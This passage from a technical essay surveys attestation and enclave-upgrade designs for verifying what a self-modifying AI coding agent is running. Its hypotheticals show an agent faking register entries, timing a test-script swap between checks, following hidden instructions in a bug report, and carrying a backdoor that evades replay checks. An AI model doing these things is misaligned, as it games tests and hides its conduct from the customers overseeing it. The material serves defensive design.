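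*TPMSpy* (2026) has this limit on ordinary Linux machines. It watches the measurements that a virtual machine sends to its virtual TPM and compares them with the machine's own event log. It can detect dropped, added, reordered or modified entries even if an attacker controls the machine, but it cannot detect a component that the machine never measured, because there is no measurement to observe.

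The agent could also make a false entry by extending the register with the hash of a harmless script and then running a different one. The register, the log and the quote would all match each other.

The record is reliable up to and including the first program that the verifier doesn't trust. Suppose programs *P₁*, *P₂*, *P₃* and so on start one another, and each is supposed to hash the next before starting it. The verifier trusts the programs up to *P_k* to do this properly. *P_k* recorded *P_k+1* before that program ran its first instruction, and the extend rule stops *P_k+1* from erasing the entry. But *P_k+1* is responsible for recording *P_k+2*, and the verifier has no reason to believe that it did, so the verifier can't rely on any entry after the one for *P_k+1*.

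If every version of an agent's scaffold measures its successor, the first version to cheat will be on record, because its predecessor measured it correctly. After an accident, an investigator with copies of all the recorded versions might be able to find it. But a customer deciding today whether to send the agent source code needs to know what is running now.

### Where the measuring code has to run

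The record can continue past the first untrusted program only if a trusted program keeps making the entries while the untrusted one runs. The changing part of the system must be unable to alter the measuring code or to run new code that the measuring code hasn't hashed. A hardware register alone ensures neither. TDX prevents the guest from rewriting its registers, but the guest's software controls what goes into them.

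Processors enforce this kind of separation with privilege levels. Schneider and colleagues list four on most modern processors, from least to most privileged: applications, the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware. Software at one level can protect its memory from the levels below, so the measuring code should run at a higher level than the agent.

The simplest arrangement is to run the agent as an ordinary application and let the Linux kernel do the measuring with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* explains that IMA continues the boot-time measurements after the system has started, for instance by hashing kernel extensions before they execute, and records the results in the TPM's registers. An agent without administrator rights can't switch IMA off, but one with those rights could load a kernel extension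 that does. IMA would record that extension first, but any later entries would be unreliable. An agent that exploited a bug to alter the kernel in memory might not leave even that one entry.

Many people would rather not rely on the Linux kernel, which is large and has had many such bugs. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor is the natural alternative, and the method behind *TPMSpy* depends on it to forward the measurements faithfully. In a protected virtual machine, however, the hypervisor belongs to the cloud company, which the customer wanted to keep out.

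AMD's SEV-SNP adds a second set of four privilege levels inside the virtual machine, from VMPL0, the most privileged, to VMPL3. Mao and Chang (2026), in *PS-UIE*, explain that all four share the same memory, but the hardware keeps a table of which level may read, write or execute each page. Software at a more privileged level can restrict the levels below it, so a small monitor can run at VMPL0 while Linux, including its kernel, runs at VMPL1. *The Road to Trust* (2024) describes a system that uses these levels to protect a virtual TPM from the guest's operating system, which gives AMD machines a place to put the registers. The launch digest covers the initial permissions of every page, so a verifier can also confirm that the monitor's pages were inaccessible to the kernel at the start.

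Mao and Chang built a measuring system on these levels. Code in the guest kernel intercepts any attempt to make a compiled program or library executable, and sends a request to a monitor at VMPL0. The monitor reads the program from memory, hashes it, writes a log entry, extends a register in a virtual TPM and replies. It can just record the program, or it can refuse any program whose hash isn't on a list signed by a trusted third party. For a self-modifying agent, the third party would have to sign every new program before its first run, so recording is more practical.

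With enforcement on, starting a 4 KB program took 1.11 times as long as usual, and starting a 1 MB program took 9.19 times as long, mainly because the monitor had more to hash. The paper calls its overheads acceptable, and they probably are for a server that starts a few programs and leaves them running, but a coding agent may start hundreds of compilers and test programs in an hour.

Mao and Chang assume that the code in the guest kernel faithfully sends its requests to the monitor, and this gap matters more than the design's speed. A compromised kernel could run a program without sending a request, so the design moves the self-reporting problem from the agent to the kernel. This still improves on a scaffold that measures itself, because the agent would have to compromise the kernel first. AMD's hardware appears to allow a stricter design. The permissions for each page include separate bits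 for execution by applications and by the kernel, so a monitor at VMPL0 could block execution on every page it hasn't hashed. The kernel then couldn't run new machine code without first sending the monitor a request.

Even this stricter design would not measure scripts. Mao and Chang cover compiled programs, shared libraries and the loader that starts them. The Python interpreter would get an entry, but run_tests.py would not, because the interpreter only reads it. The operator could modify Python to send every script to the monitor before running it. But a script runs in the same process as the interpreter and can alter the interpreter's memory, so each script would need to start in a new process. The shell and every other approved program that runs instructions written as text would need a similar change.

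### Measuring an agent in layers

Omega, a system Bodea and colleagues described in December 2025, applies these privilege levels to AI agents. A monitor with a virtual TPM runs at VMPL0. The platform software that starts agents and handles their communication runs at VMPL1. The agents and the language model run at VMPL2, each in its own sandbox.

Measurement happens in layers, and the hardware measures only the monitor. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform's kernel. Their hashes go into the virtual TPM, and start-up continues only if they match reference values stored in the monitor. The platform also checks the graphics processor that will run the model and includes a hash of that processor's attestation report in the virtual machine's report. When a customer first uses an agent, the platform fetches the agent's code, model, adapters and policy, hashes them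 and saves the hashes. After each task, it hashes the customer's input and the agent's answer and combines these hashes with the saved ones in a report.

Saving the hashes is what makes this affordable. Bodea and colleagues measured the following times, averaged over 100 runs:

| Layer | Time to attest |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 s |
| Model | 15.6 s |
| Agent | 1.6 s |
| Input and output of one task | about 0.2 s |

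Attestation takes about 25.7 seconds for the first task and can take as little as 0.2 seconds for later ones. The time saving depends on the agent's code staying the same. If the coding agent rewrites its scaffold inside the sandbox, the platform will keep reporting the saved hash of the old scaffold.

Hashing the agent again before every task would add about 1.6 seconds, which is very little compared with the time a coding agent spends on a bug. An agent that fine-tuned its own model would need more time, since hashing the model takes 15.6 seconds and a larger one would take longer. So hashing time isn't a serious obstacle to measuring an agent that changes itself. Making sure the platform detects every change is harder.

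Omega could record some of the scripts that its agents write, because the agents have no direct access to storage or the network. To save anything, an agent has to call the platform, which adds it to a log with a counter that reveals any attempt to restore an older copy. The platform could extend a register with each script saved this way, and the agent could not stop it. But an agent can also write a script in working memory, run it and discard it without calling the platform, and the record would omit that script.

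Bodea and colleagues also checked the attestation protocol with an automated prover. The prover confirmed that if a customer accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the customer's result from the request. The proof covers the exchange of messages and assumes the hardware's reports are sound.

The prototype does not yet have the separation its design depends on. Bodea and colleagues tested it without the privilege levels or the measured start-up, and estimated from the overhead of switching levels that adding them would slow an agent by at most 0.03%. The estimate seems plausible, but it covers only speed, not whether the monitor would withstand an attack by the agent. Mao and Chang's prototype does put its monitor at VMPL0, but it measures compiled programs rather than an agent's scripts, adapters or prompts.

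## Can a verifier notice a change made between two checks?

A hash describes the agent's files at one moment. Suppose a trusted component, which the coding agent cannot alter, computes new hashes of all the agent's scripts every ten minutes at the customer's request. The agent can still change a script after one check and change it back before the next, without either hash showing the change. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem, in which something is true when a party checks it but false when the party relies on it.

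### What a check every ten minutes misses

Say the checks fall at 12:00, 12:10 and 12:20. At 12:03 the agent replaces run_tests.py with the version that skips slow tests. At 12:04 it tests a fix with that version and delivers the fix to the customer, and at 12:05 it restores the original script. All three quotes are accurate and contain the approved hash, but the agent never tested the fix properly.

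If checks are ten minutes apart and a two-minute change starts at a random moment, a check falls within the change with probability 2/10. After ten such changes at independent times, the customer has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of having noticed at least one. That rate is decent for catching accidental changes, but an agent that knows the schedule can avoid detection by making each change just after a check.

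Checking at random times helps only to a limited extent. De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, point out that the request for a measurement arrives over an untrusted channel, so malware can erase itself when it detects a request. The coding agent would only have to restore one file before the hashing starts. The trusted component could avoid giving this warning by choosing its own measurement times and storing the results, but there would still be gaps between measurements.

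To catch every two-minute change, the customer has to check at least every two minutes, and shorter changes need shorter gaps. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues work out the cost for a small processor. Hashing 4 KB of program memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second. If the fastest malware could infect the device, do its work and erase itself in 1 million cycles, the device could do less than 1 million cycles of useful work between checks. The share of its time left for useful work would be below

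1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 3,600,000) ≈ 22%

The example favors the defender, since malware that only has to switch one output pin would need far fewer cycles. The coding agent runs on a much faster machine but has more to hash. The Omega prototype needs 1.6 seconds to attest an agent, so a check every two minutes would take up only about 1.3% of the time. But a program can overwrite a short script, run it and restore it in less than 1.6 seconds, so no practical schedule would catch every change. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), likewise concludes that frequent attestation shrinks the window but cannot entirely remove it.

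### Attesting the time of the last change

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose recording when the program last changed, so that a verifier can detect changes made between checks. Their design, RATA, is for the small, cheap processors in sensors and appliances, which have about 64 KB of addressable memory. In one of their examples, an attacker could install software that makes a city's electricity meters report false readings, then restore the original just before the daily check.

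RATA adds a small circuit that watches for writes to program memory. The first version, RATA_A, needs a reliable clock on the device. On every write, the circuit copies the current time into a reserved location called the Latest Modification Time, or LMT. Software can read the LMT but not change it, and any attempt to do so resets the device. The reserved location is itself part of the memory that the device hashes for the verifier:

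*H* = HMAC(*k*, contents of program memory, including the LMT)

HMAC is a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the key. The device derives this key, *k*, from its secret key and the verifier's challenge. The verifier picks a time *t₀*, such as just after the last update it authorised, and accepts the answer only if the LMT is earlier than *t₀* and *H* matches the expected contents.

Many small devices have no secure clock, so RATA_B uses the verifier's challenges as time stamps. When the device answers an authenticated request, the circuit checks whether program memory has changed since the previous request. If it has, the circuit stores the new challenge in the LMT; otherwise the old one stays. The verifier records when it sent each challenge, so it can tell which two requests the last change fell between. The device must authenticate requests because an attacker could otherwise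 change the program and then replay an old challenge to backdate the change.

Suppose a small device received an approved update at 08:55 and then went through the same two-minute change as the coding agent.

| Check | Hash of the program | Last change according to RATA_A | Challenge stored by RATA_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Matches | 08:55 | The one sent at 09:00 |
| 12:10 | Matches | 12:05 | The one sent at 12:10 |
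| 12:20 | Matches | 12:05 | The one sent at 12:10 |

Restoring the original program is also a write, so malware cannot erase itself without updating the record. An attacker who reprograms the device through a cable has to restart it, which updates the record too.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues consider an attacker who controls all the device's software and tries to make the verifier accept an answer even though program memory differed from the expected contents at some moment after *t₀*. They prove that the attacker has only a negligible chance of success if the underlying attestation scheme is secure. The proof does not cover attacks on the hardware. They also used an automated checker to confirm that the circuit follows its rules. They report that the design needs little extra hardware and adds no running time. It can also make attestation faster, because a device whose program has not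 changed doesn't need to rehash all of it.

RATA reveals very little about the code that ran between two checks. The LMT holds only the time of the latest change, so the verifier can't distinguish one change from fifty. The verifier has no copy or hash of the temporary program and no record of what it did. Even a write that replaced a byte with the same byte would update the LMT.

RATA also does not detect changes to data. This is reasonable on processors that can execute only what is in program memory, but the coding agent's scripts, prompts and notes are all data. If the circuit monitored these too, the LMT would nearly always be a few seconds old, because the agent writes to its memory all day. A runtime register with an event log would be more useful, since it records each version's hash, not just a time. RATA might suit the agent's model weights, which should never change after loading.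 A single time stamp from after loading on that part of memory would be enough reason to stop sending the agent work.

### Recording the path a program takes

Attackers can also misuse a program without changing its code, so every hash of the code will still match. Many programs in C and C++ have bugs that let an attacker write outside the intended area of memory. The attacker can then overwrite the address a function should return to and make the program jump between fragments of its own code in an order its developers never intended.

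Control-flow attestation, which C-FLAT introduced for embedded devices in 2016, records the order in which the code ran. Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, in their 2024 survey *SoK: Runtime Integrity*, describe the usual exchange:

1. The verifier sends a challenge and asks the device to carry out an operation.
2. While the program runs, a root of trust on the device logs the jumps whose destinations depend on the running program.
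3. The root of trust authenticates the log, the challenge and a hash of the program together.
4. The verifier analyses the logged path, for instance by comparing it with a *control-flow graph*, a map of all the jumps the program can legitimately make.

If a payment program's log shows a jump straight into the transfer routine, past the code that checks the spending limit, the verifier should reject the payment.

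Ammar and colleagues find that computing an exact control-flow graph for a complex program is still an unsolved problem. Many practical defences use a looser graph, which allows some illegitimate jumps. An attacker can also stay within the graph by corrupting data, such as a loop counter, so that the program takes a permitted path it wouldn't otherwise have taken. Complete logs take a lot of storage and bandwidth, and coarser ones leave out evidence. Some schemes also don't ensure that the log reaches the verifier. If it doesn't arrive, the verifier can refuse to rely on the result but may never find out what went wrong.

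Logging overhead depends heavily on where the logging code runs. If it runs in a separate process or protected environment, the processor has to switch to it for every event. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes ARA, a system that runs the logging code inside the application's own process instead. ARA uses a recent feature of ARM processors that assigns each page of memory to a domain. A single register controls which domains the running code can read, write or execute, and changing it takes one instruction.

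Before starting the application, ARA's own code sets up the domains, checks that the application contains no instruction that could change the register, and installs a filter on the application's calls to the operating system. The phone's ordinary attestation service measures this start-up code, so a verifier can confirm that the separation was in place. While the application runs, ARA can log the application's jumps and system calls and sign a report.

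For frequent measurements of this kind, ARA performed roughly 30 to 55 times better than a version with the logger in a separate process. This compares two ways of protecting the logger, so it doesn't show how much slower an application runs with ARA than with no protection. ARA also depends on a trustworthy operating-system kernel, which many customers of a rented server would be unwilling to assume.

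### Recording everything that goes in

In *EXIA*, a 2026 conference paper, Huang, Kao and colleagues criticise control-flow attestation because the verifier has to learn a program's correct paths from many runs, and because attacks that change only data can get past it. They observe that these attacks begin with an unexpected write from outside, so EXIA hashes every external input before it reaches the protected program and combines the hashes in order. A component with higher privileges than the program keeps the result, so a compromised program can't alter it. On AMD processors, this component uses the same privilege levels as Mao and Chang's monitor.

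The verifier is usually the user who sent the inputs. The user hashes the same inputs in the same order and compares the result with the value returned with the answer. If an attacker on the host has added, changed or reordered an input, the values differ and the user discards the answer.

EXIA's overhead is fairly low. It added 0.47% to the training time of a small GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters, and between 0.29% and 1.38% to database work. Its overhead for running two small trained image models ranged from 0.53% to 18.30%, depending on the model and the number of images processed at once.

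The main restriction is that the verifier must already know every input. This is possible for a public training set or an application with a single user. It isn't possible for a coding agent that reads web pages, downloads software packages and sees the output of its own tests, because the customer has no independent list of those inputs. EXIA could give the customer a reliable record of what the agent read, but the customer would then have to judge each item.

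Huang and colleagues treat a bug triggered by legitimate input as a reliability problem rather than a security problem. This distinction is hard to maintain for a language model. A customer's own repository might contain a bug report with hidden instructions, and the agent might follow them and rewrite its skills, even though the input would match the customer's record exactly.

### Why these records do not fit an AI agent well

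Control-flow attestation assumes that the verifier has the program and can say which paths are legitimate. When the coding agent writes a new script, the verifier has no control-flow graph for it. A log of jumps inside the Python interpreter would not help much, because the interpreter takes legitimate paths whether the script is good or bad. Someone could build a graph for each new script before it runs, but the graph would only describe what the script can do, not whether the customer wants it done. ARA checks the safety of the application's instructions when they are loaded, so it would also have to repeat this check for any machine code the agent compiled later.

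EXIA instead assumes that the program is deterministic, so its starting state and inputs fix everything it does afterward, including any edits to its own files. A customer who knew both could run a second copy and calculate which scripts the agent should now have. But a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two copies of the agent with the same inputs would soon have different scripts.

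Turning off random word choice doesn't always make a model's answers repeatable. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) repeatedly sent the same prompts to nine models from seven providers, using the setting that should always give the most likely word. Zhou then measured the fraction of characters that matched, position by position, between two answers from the same model. The average was 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Between different models, it was 0.114. This measure is strict, because one extra word near the start shifts everything after it. Comparing file hashes is stricter still, because a single different character changes the hash.

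Replay can still provide statistical evidence about the model. Zhou trained hidden misbehaviour into copies of three open models and compared their answers with the originals'. Replay detected at least 90% of the substitutions in every configuration. This could be useful when the model runs on a provider's server and the customer can't hash its weights, but the customer needs access to an unmodified copy for comparison. Zhou also shows, with 99% confidence, that a model that passes 50 random checks will fail the comparison on at most about 9% of similar prompts. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a rare phrase could easily stay within that limit.

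Exact replay may be possible for the example agent. Its weights are public, and Zhou cites earlier work that achieved bit-for-bit identical outputs on fixed graphics hardware. The customer would also need a record of every web page and test result the agent saw. A customer able to replay the job might as well run the agent on their own hardware. Zhou also notes that re-running a job takes at least as much computing as the original run, so at most half the computing does useful work.

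### Checking before a risky action

A customer may not need to know what the agent's code was at every moment, if it can check the code whenever the agent is about to do something important. Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, an IETF draft, start from the fact that an agent's model, tools and policies can change while an encrypted connection stays open. Evidence from the start of the connection may then be out of date. They set two requirements:

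- Before a high-impact operation, the other party must be able to get fresh evidence that covers both the platform and the agent's current state. The evidence has to belong to that connection, so that nobody can pass off another machine's evidence.
- Getting the evidence should not require setting up the whole connection again.

The draft does not specify a mechanism, and it expired in May 2026. Mihalcea's later draft includes the same use case and gives payments, configuration changes and privileged commands as examples.

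In the timeline, a check at 12:04, when the agent delivers the fix, would have found the altered run_tests.py. But if the agent tested the fix at 12:03 and restored the script before delivering, the check would find nothing wrong. A check at the moment of action covers only the code in place at that moment. To cover the code that prepared the action as well, the customer would also need the log of everything that ran since the job began.

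Jiang and Wang also suggest triggering attestation when something detects a relevant change. This avoids pointless checks, but because of the self-reporting problem, the detector has to be outside the agent's control.

Zhou proposes a detector for changes to an agent's tools. The agent's certificate contains a hash of its *skills manifest*, a list with each tool's name, version, permissions and code hash. When the agent asks to use a credential, the verifier hashes the current list and compares:

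SHA-256(current manifest) = hash in the certificate?

If an agent's current list of tools differs from the certified list, the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation authorises the new list. For example, an agent certified to write code and run tests would lose access after adding a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. Hashing a list of ten tools took about 5 microseconds. All of Zhou's checks together added about 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call, which typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

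Zhou deliberately leaves memory out of the manifest so that ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate. For closed-source tools, the manifest hashes only the public description, so a supplier can replace the underlying code unnoticed. Zhou acknowledges that the manifest can't limit what an agent does with a shell, a limitation it shares with Kurtz and Krawiecka's fixed tool list. The verifier hashes whatever list it receives, so a trusted component has to compile that list.

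Zhou considers frequent re-authorisation a minor burden. In the paper's example, ten tools updated weekly need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking under 100 microseconds. This leaves out the time of the person who is supposed to review each change. Zhou also suggests certificates that accept a range of versions of a tool, which would save work only by letting some changes through without a new decision.

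*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* makes a similar comparison just before the agent's model runs. In its tests, the system without this check never stopped an attack that silently replaced the model, because the new model did the task. With the check, the system stopped every such attack. For attacks that tampered with the system prompt, the check raised the share stopped from 27% to 100%. Comparing the model and tools took 0.2 microseconds.

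However, the testbed made this comparison only once, when a request first entered a simulated group of organisations. It did not check agents that the request reached later, so a change after entry would have gone unnoticed. ATI's separate software package uses a signed report instead of the testbed's unsigned comparison. If the caller's identity token lists an approved configuration, the package requires a report with every request, and the receiving organisation compares the report with what the token lists. But the caller's own host produces the report, and a compromised host can falsify it. The success rates come from the testbed, not from this package.

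### Deciding whether a change is acceptable

Judging what new code will do is harder than detecting that the code has changed. Even a perfect detector would report a correction to run_tests.py in the same way as the edit that skips slow tests. Ideally, the customer could confirm that a change followed a policy the customer accepts, but Mihalcea knows of no current system that offers this.

A customer can still set rules that don't depend on understanding the code. It could refuse any change to the weights, require a signature for changes to the scaffold, and let the agent add notes to its memory freely. Such rules work best for parts that rarely change, since a reviewer would struggle to keep up with an agent that adds twenty skills a day. The customer could instead refuse every unapproved skill, but the agent would then lose access to the customer's code each time it learned something, even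 a fix for a fault in its own tests.

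## How can a new version inherit the old version's keys and identity?

Even when a customer approves a change to the coding agent, the new version may be unable to read the old version's data. Suppose the approved agent, V0, has the launch measurement 7c1e. It encrypts customers' repositories and its own skills with a data key, and it signs its answers with an identity key that customers recognise. The agent then writes V1, whose image has the measurement b306. V1 needs both keys to continue V0's work, but the hardware is supposed to keep V0's keys away from every other program. Someone therefore has to build an exception for V1, which an attacker can also try to use.

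### Sealing to a program or to its publisher

A protected program loses its memory when it stops, so it has to keep its secrets on disk in encrypted form. *Sealing* means encrypting data under a key that the hardware gives only to software with a stated identity. On Intel's SGX, the processor derives the key from a secret of its own and one of two identities, which the enclave chooses:

sealing key = KDF(processor secret, MRENCLAVE) or KDF(processor secret, MRSIGNER)

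A key derivation function (KDF) is a kind of hash that produces keys. MRENCLAVE is the launch measurement. MRSIGNER is a hash of the publisher's public key. The publisher signs each release with the matching private key, so all its releases share one MRSIGNER.

If the coding agent's hardware offers the same choice, these programs could open V0's data on the same machine:

| Program | Sealed to V0's measurement | Sealed to the publisher's key |
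|---|---|---|
| V0 after a restart | Yes | Yes |
| V0 after it has edited its own scripts while running | Yes | Yes |
| V1, signed by the publisher | No | Yes |
| An older, flawed version, signed by the publisher | No | Yes, unless the publisher's settings exclude it |
| A malicious program, signed by the publisher | No | Yes |

Any successor that starts from a new image loses access to a key sealed to the old version's launch measurement, even if the new image only fixes a security hole. But the hardware still supplies that key to an agent that rewrites itself in place, because the launch measurement does not change.

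Sealing to the publisher's key makes upgrades easy, but customers have to trust everything the publisher has ever signed. Chen and Zhang warn that an attacker could use an outdated enclave with a known flaw to compromise newer ones from the same publisher. Some SGX processors can add product numbers and a configuration value to the identity, which narrows the group of programs that share a key. Chen and Zhang doubt that this helps much, because it depends on developers managing the settings properly.

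### Secret Network's change of policy

Secret Network is a blockchain, a shared record that many independently run computers keep in agreement. Its computers, called nodes, process private data in SGX enclaves, and all the enclaves share a secret called the consensus seed.

*Hard forks and network upgrades*, an early post on the network's forum, favored sealing the network's secrets to the exact measurement of the enclave's code, because the other policy would let whoever distributed the code decrypt all of the network's data. But a hard fork, an upgrade that every node has to adopt, changes that code and therefore its measurement. After the first hard fork, no node could have recovered its secrets, and the whole record would have become unreadable. The post suggested that the old enclave could pass the secrets to the new one.

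In 2020 the developer, SCRT Labs, sealed the seed to its own signing key anyway. *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing*, a later post on the same forum, explains that this made upgrades easy. Handover code would have been complicated, and a bug in it could have ruined an upgrade. The later post announces that SCRT Labs has now written that code. It works roughly as follows:

1. The validators, the nodes that vote on each new block of the record, accept a proposal to upgrade.
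2. Someone sends the network a message containing the new enclave's measurement. Honest nodes drop the message if the validators have not accepted such an upgrade.
3. The old enclave finds the message in a block that the validators have signed, and stores the measurement as its permitted successor.
4. The old enclave hands over the sealed data only to an enclave with that measurement, and only if SCRT Labs has also signed the new code.

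With the double requirement, SCRT Labs can no longer open the data just by signing a new program, and a majority of voters can't give the data to a program that SCRT Labs hasn't signed. This is a real improvement, though one forum member called it "very incremental", presumably because the company keeps a veto.

SCRT Labs also had to prevent an attack that uses the official software. An attacker can start a private copy of the network, hold all the votes there and approve a malicious upgrade. The private network's secrets are worthless, but the attacker might swap sealed files between the two networks until an enclave exports the real network's secrets. SCRT Labs therefore put all the data into one sealed file, so that nobody can mix parts from different networks. The coding agent would need a similar safeguard. If the operator ran a second copy of V0 as a test system with its own approvers,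 those approvers should not be able to release the production system's keys.

The new policy adds a risk of losing access to the data. If a bug in a new enclave stops the network from starting, a repaired enclave will have a different measurement and will be unable to open the data. SCRT Labs added an emergency procedure in which validators sign the repaired enclave's measurement outside the blockchain. If the signatures represent at least 66% of the voting power and include enough validators from an approved list, the old enclave exports the keys to the repaired one. The network uses the same thresholds to accept a block, so the emergency procedure needs as much support as the ordinary one.

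SCRT Labs planned to roll all this out in stages during 2025, replacing the seed last. That last stage matters because any program the company signed could still unseal any copy of the old seed sealed to the company's key.

### Letting users move their own secrets

The messaging service Signal avoids passing keys directly from an old enclave to a new one. *Attestable Software Versioning for Stateful Confidential Computing* (Castes and Bugnion, 2022) reports that Signal's secure value recovery service, which stores users' keys in enclaves, deliberately makes each client move its own keys to the new enclave when the software changes. The client can check the new enclave's measurement first, and a user who distrusts the new version can decline to move their keys.

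This gives each user a veto, but the operator can't finish an upgrade until the clients have acted. Someone who doesn't turn on their phone for a year might miss the move.

The coding agent's customers could do the same with their repositories, since they have the originals and can resend them, but not with the skills and notes the agent wrote for itself, because they never had copies. Few customers would also want to approve several versions a day. Their software could apply a rule, such as accepting any version that a named auditor has signed, but then the auditor would be making the decision.

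### A handover from V0 to V1

If the old version is to pass on the keys directly, each version has to attest the other. V0 must not give its keys to an impostor, and V1 should not import data that an attacker has prepared. With the coding agent, the exchange could run like this:

1. The operator starts V1 next to V0.
2. V0 looks up whether b306 has the approval that its handover rule requires.
3. V1 creates a key pair and sends V0 a quote that contains b306 and the new public key.
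4. V0 checks the quote and sends V1 a quote of its own, with the measurement 7c1e.
5. V1 checks that 7c1e is the predecessor it expects.
6. V0 encrypts the data key and the identity key to V1's public key.
7. V1 decrypts the keys and seals them to b306. V0 erases its copies and stops.

V1's developer can write V0's measurement, 7c1e, into V1's code because V0 already exists. V0 has to receive V1's measurement, b306, later from a source it trusts, since V1 didn't exist when V0 was built.

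Chen and Zhang's system, MAGE, solves a related problem for programs that exist at the same time. Two enclaves can't each contain the other's measurement, because adding it to one enclave changes that enclave's own measurement. MAGE gives every enclave in a group an identical final segment of memory, which stores the unfinished hash of each member's other contents. An enclave can compute any member's measurement by adding the shared segment to that member's unfinished hash, much as the verifier in SinClave finishes a hash. Deriving one measurement takes about 22 microseconds in a group of up to 85 enclaves.

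MAGE does not support updates. If one member changes, the developers have to rebuild all the others. Chen and Zhang chose this deliberately. They assume that nobody trusts the developers, and they argue that new code changes the program's trustworthiness as well as its measurement, so people should inspect it again before anything else relies on it. For the coding agent, this would mean that V1 inherits nothing until the customers have reviewed it. The argument is hard to fault where a developer may be hostile, but the required review also delays urgent repairs. Chen and Zhang compare enclaves to programs on a blockchain, which are difficult to patch once deployed.

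### Approval by committee and notice by log

An operator that doesn't want to wait for every customer could ask a committee to approve V1. Harnik, Ta-Shma and Tsfadia (2018), in *It Takes Two to #MeToo*, designed a service that stores reports of sexual harassment and reveals one only when a second person has accused the same perpetrator. Only the service's enclaves hold the key to the reports, and Harnik and colleagues wanted this to remain true even if all the administrators turned malicious. They note that this assumes upgrading the enclave code requires additional permissions, because otherwise the administrators could approve an upgrade that prints every report.

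Another approach is to tell users about an update before it runs. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) first load a small, fixed framework into the protected environment, and the developer sends the application code afterward. For each update, the framework checks the developer's signature, sends users a hash of the new code, adds the hash to an append-only log and then starts the code. The application runs in a sandbox, so a malicious update can't suppress the notice or erase the log entry.

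A public record of this kind is called a *transparency log*. Dauterman and colleagues took the idea from the web, where public logs let anyone find certificates that an authority should not have issued. The log makes a bad update difficult to hide, but does not prevent it. In their design, the developer also publishes the source code, so auditors can hash it, compare the result with the log and read the code to see what the program does. The service runs on several independent machines, ideally with different makes of secure hardware, and users check that all the logs agree.

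In one test, producing a signature took 10.2 milliseconds without protection and 15.8 milliseconds in the sandbox on Amazon's protected hardware. Most of the extra time came from the sandbox.

Dauterman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers only limited protection against a malicious developer, who can hide a backdoor in published code. They suggest that developers of very sensitive services give up the ability to push updates. Notice of an update alone also does not protect data that a service already holds. When V0's customers learn that V1 is about to start, they can stop sending new work, but V1 will still get the old repositories unless they can also stop the handover.

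### Putting the history into the measurement

Castes and Bugnion include the sequence of versions in what the hardware measures. They separate the software editor, who publishes reproducible builds but can never access the data, from the operator, who runs the service and may be hostile.

The operator decides when to upgrade, but first has to commit the new version's measurement to a public white list run by a party that the users trust. The operator then starts the new enclave with a few extra pages of memory that list the earlier versions. In Castes and Bugnion's example, the service has run versions 1, 3 and 4 and is moving to version 5. The old and new histories are

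*H₄* = [*M₁*, *M₃*, *M₄*]
*H₅* = [*M₁*, *M₃*, *M₄*, *M₅*]

where *Mᵢ* is the measurement of version *i*'s code without the history pages. Version 2 is missing because the operator never used it. An enclave A will migrate its data to an enclave B only if

*H_A* ⊂ *H_B* and *H_B* ⊂ white list

Here ⊂ means that every entry on the left also appears on the right, in the same order. B therefore can't omit a version that once held the data or include one the operator has not made public.

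The history changes the launch measurement, so a user can't look up the expected value in a published table. Castes and Bugnion also rely on an unfinished hash, which the operator stores in the history pages. The user can finish the hash without the history pages to get *M₅*, or add them first to get the measurement that should appear in the quote. If that measurement matches the quote, the user knows both the application and its history.

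Users can approve each version by hand, or they can rely on the requirement that the operator publicly commit to every version. Castes and Bugnion were still building a prototype in 2022. They point out that the measurement proves only what is written in the history pages. Those pages describe the real history only if each enclave in the chain followed the migration rule.

### Running two versions during an upgrade

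A large service usually runs many copies of a program and replaces them gradually. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) recommends that verifiers add the new version's reference values before the rollout begins and accept both versions while it lasts. A verifier that switched too early would reject copies not yet upgraded. Verifiers stop accepting the old version once the rollout succeeds, or the new one if it fails and the operator returns to the old version.

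This is sensible advice for avoiding downtime, though it covers the lists that verifiers keep rather than the transfer of keys. But if the upgrade fixes a security flaw, verifiers will keep accepting the flawed version until the rollout ends. If an agent replaces itself every four hours, a slow rollout could still be running when the next one starts, and verifiers would have to accept three or four versions at once.

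### An update that keeps its state

Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) describe a complete update protocol in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*. They say that no commercial TEE offers secure support for a program's whole life, including updates that preserve its data. Their system, Keyfort, is for RISC-V, an open processor design, and is intended for cars and small connected devices. It adds about 750 lines of code to the Security Monitor, the trusted firmware that starts and isolates enclaves.

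1. An authorised party gives the monitor the program's identifier and a version number higher than the current one.
2. The monitor creates the new enclave but does not let it run.
3. The old enclave requests a transport key, encrypts its state with it and stops accepting input.
4. The monitor pauses the old enclave and activates the new one, which requests the same key and decrypts the state.
5. The new enclave reports success. The monitor records the new version number, destroys the old enclave and only then lets the new one accept input.

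The monitor derives the transport key as

*k* = H(*s*, *m_S*, *m_D*)

where *s* is a fresh random number, and *m_S* and *m_D* are the measurements of the old and new enclaves. No other pair of programs gets this key, and if an update fails, the next attempt uses a different one. If the new enclave doesn't report success in time, the monitor destroys it and resumes the old one.

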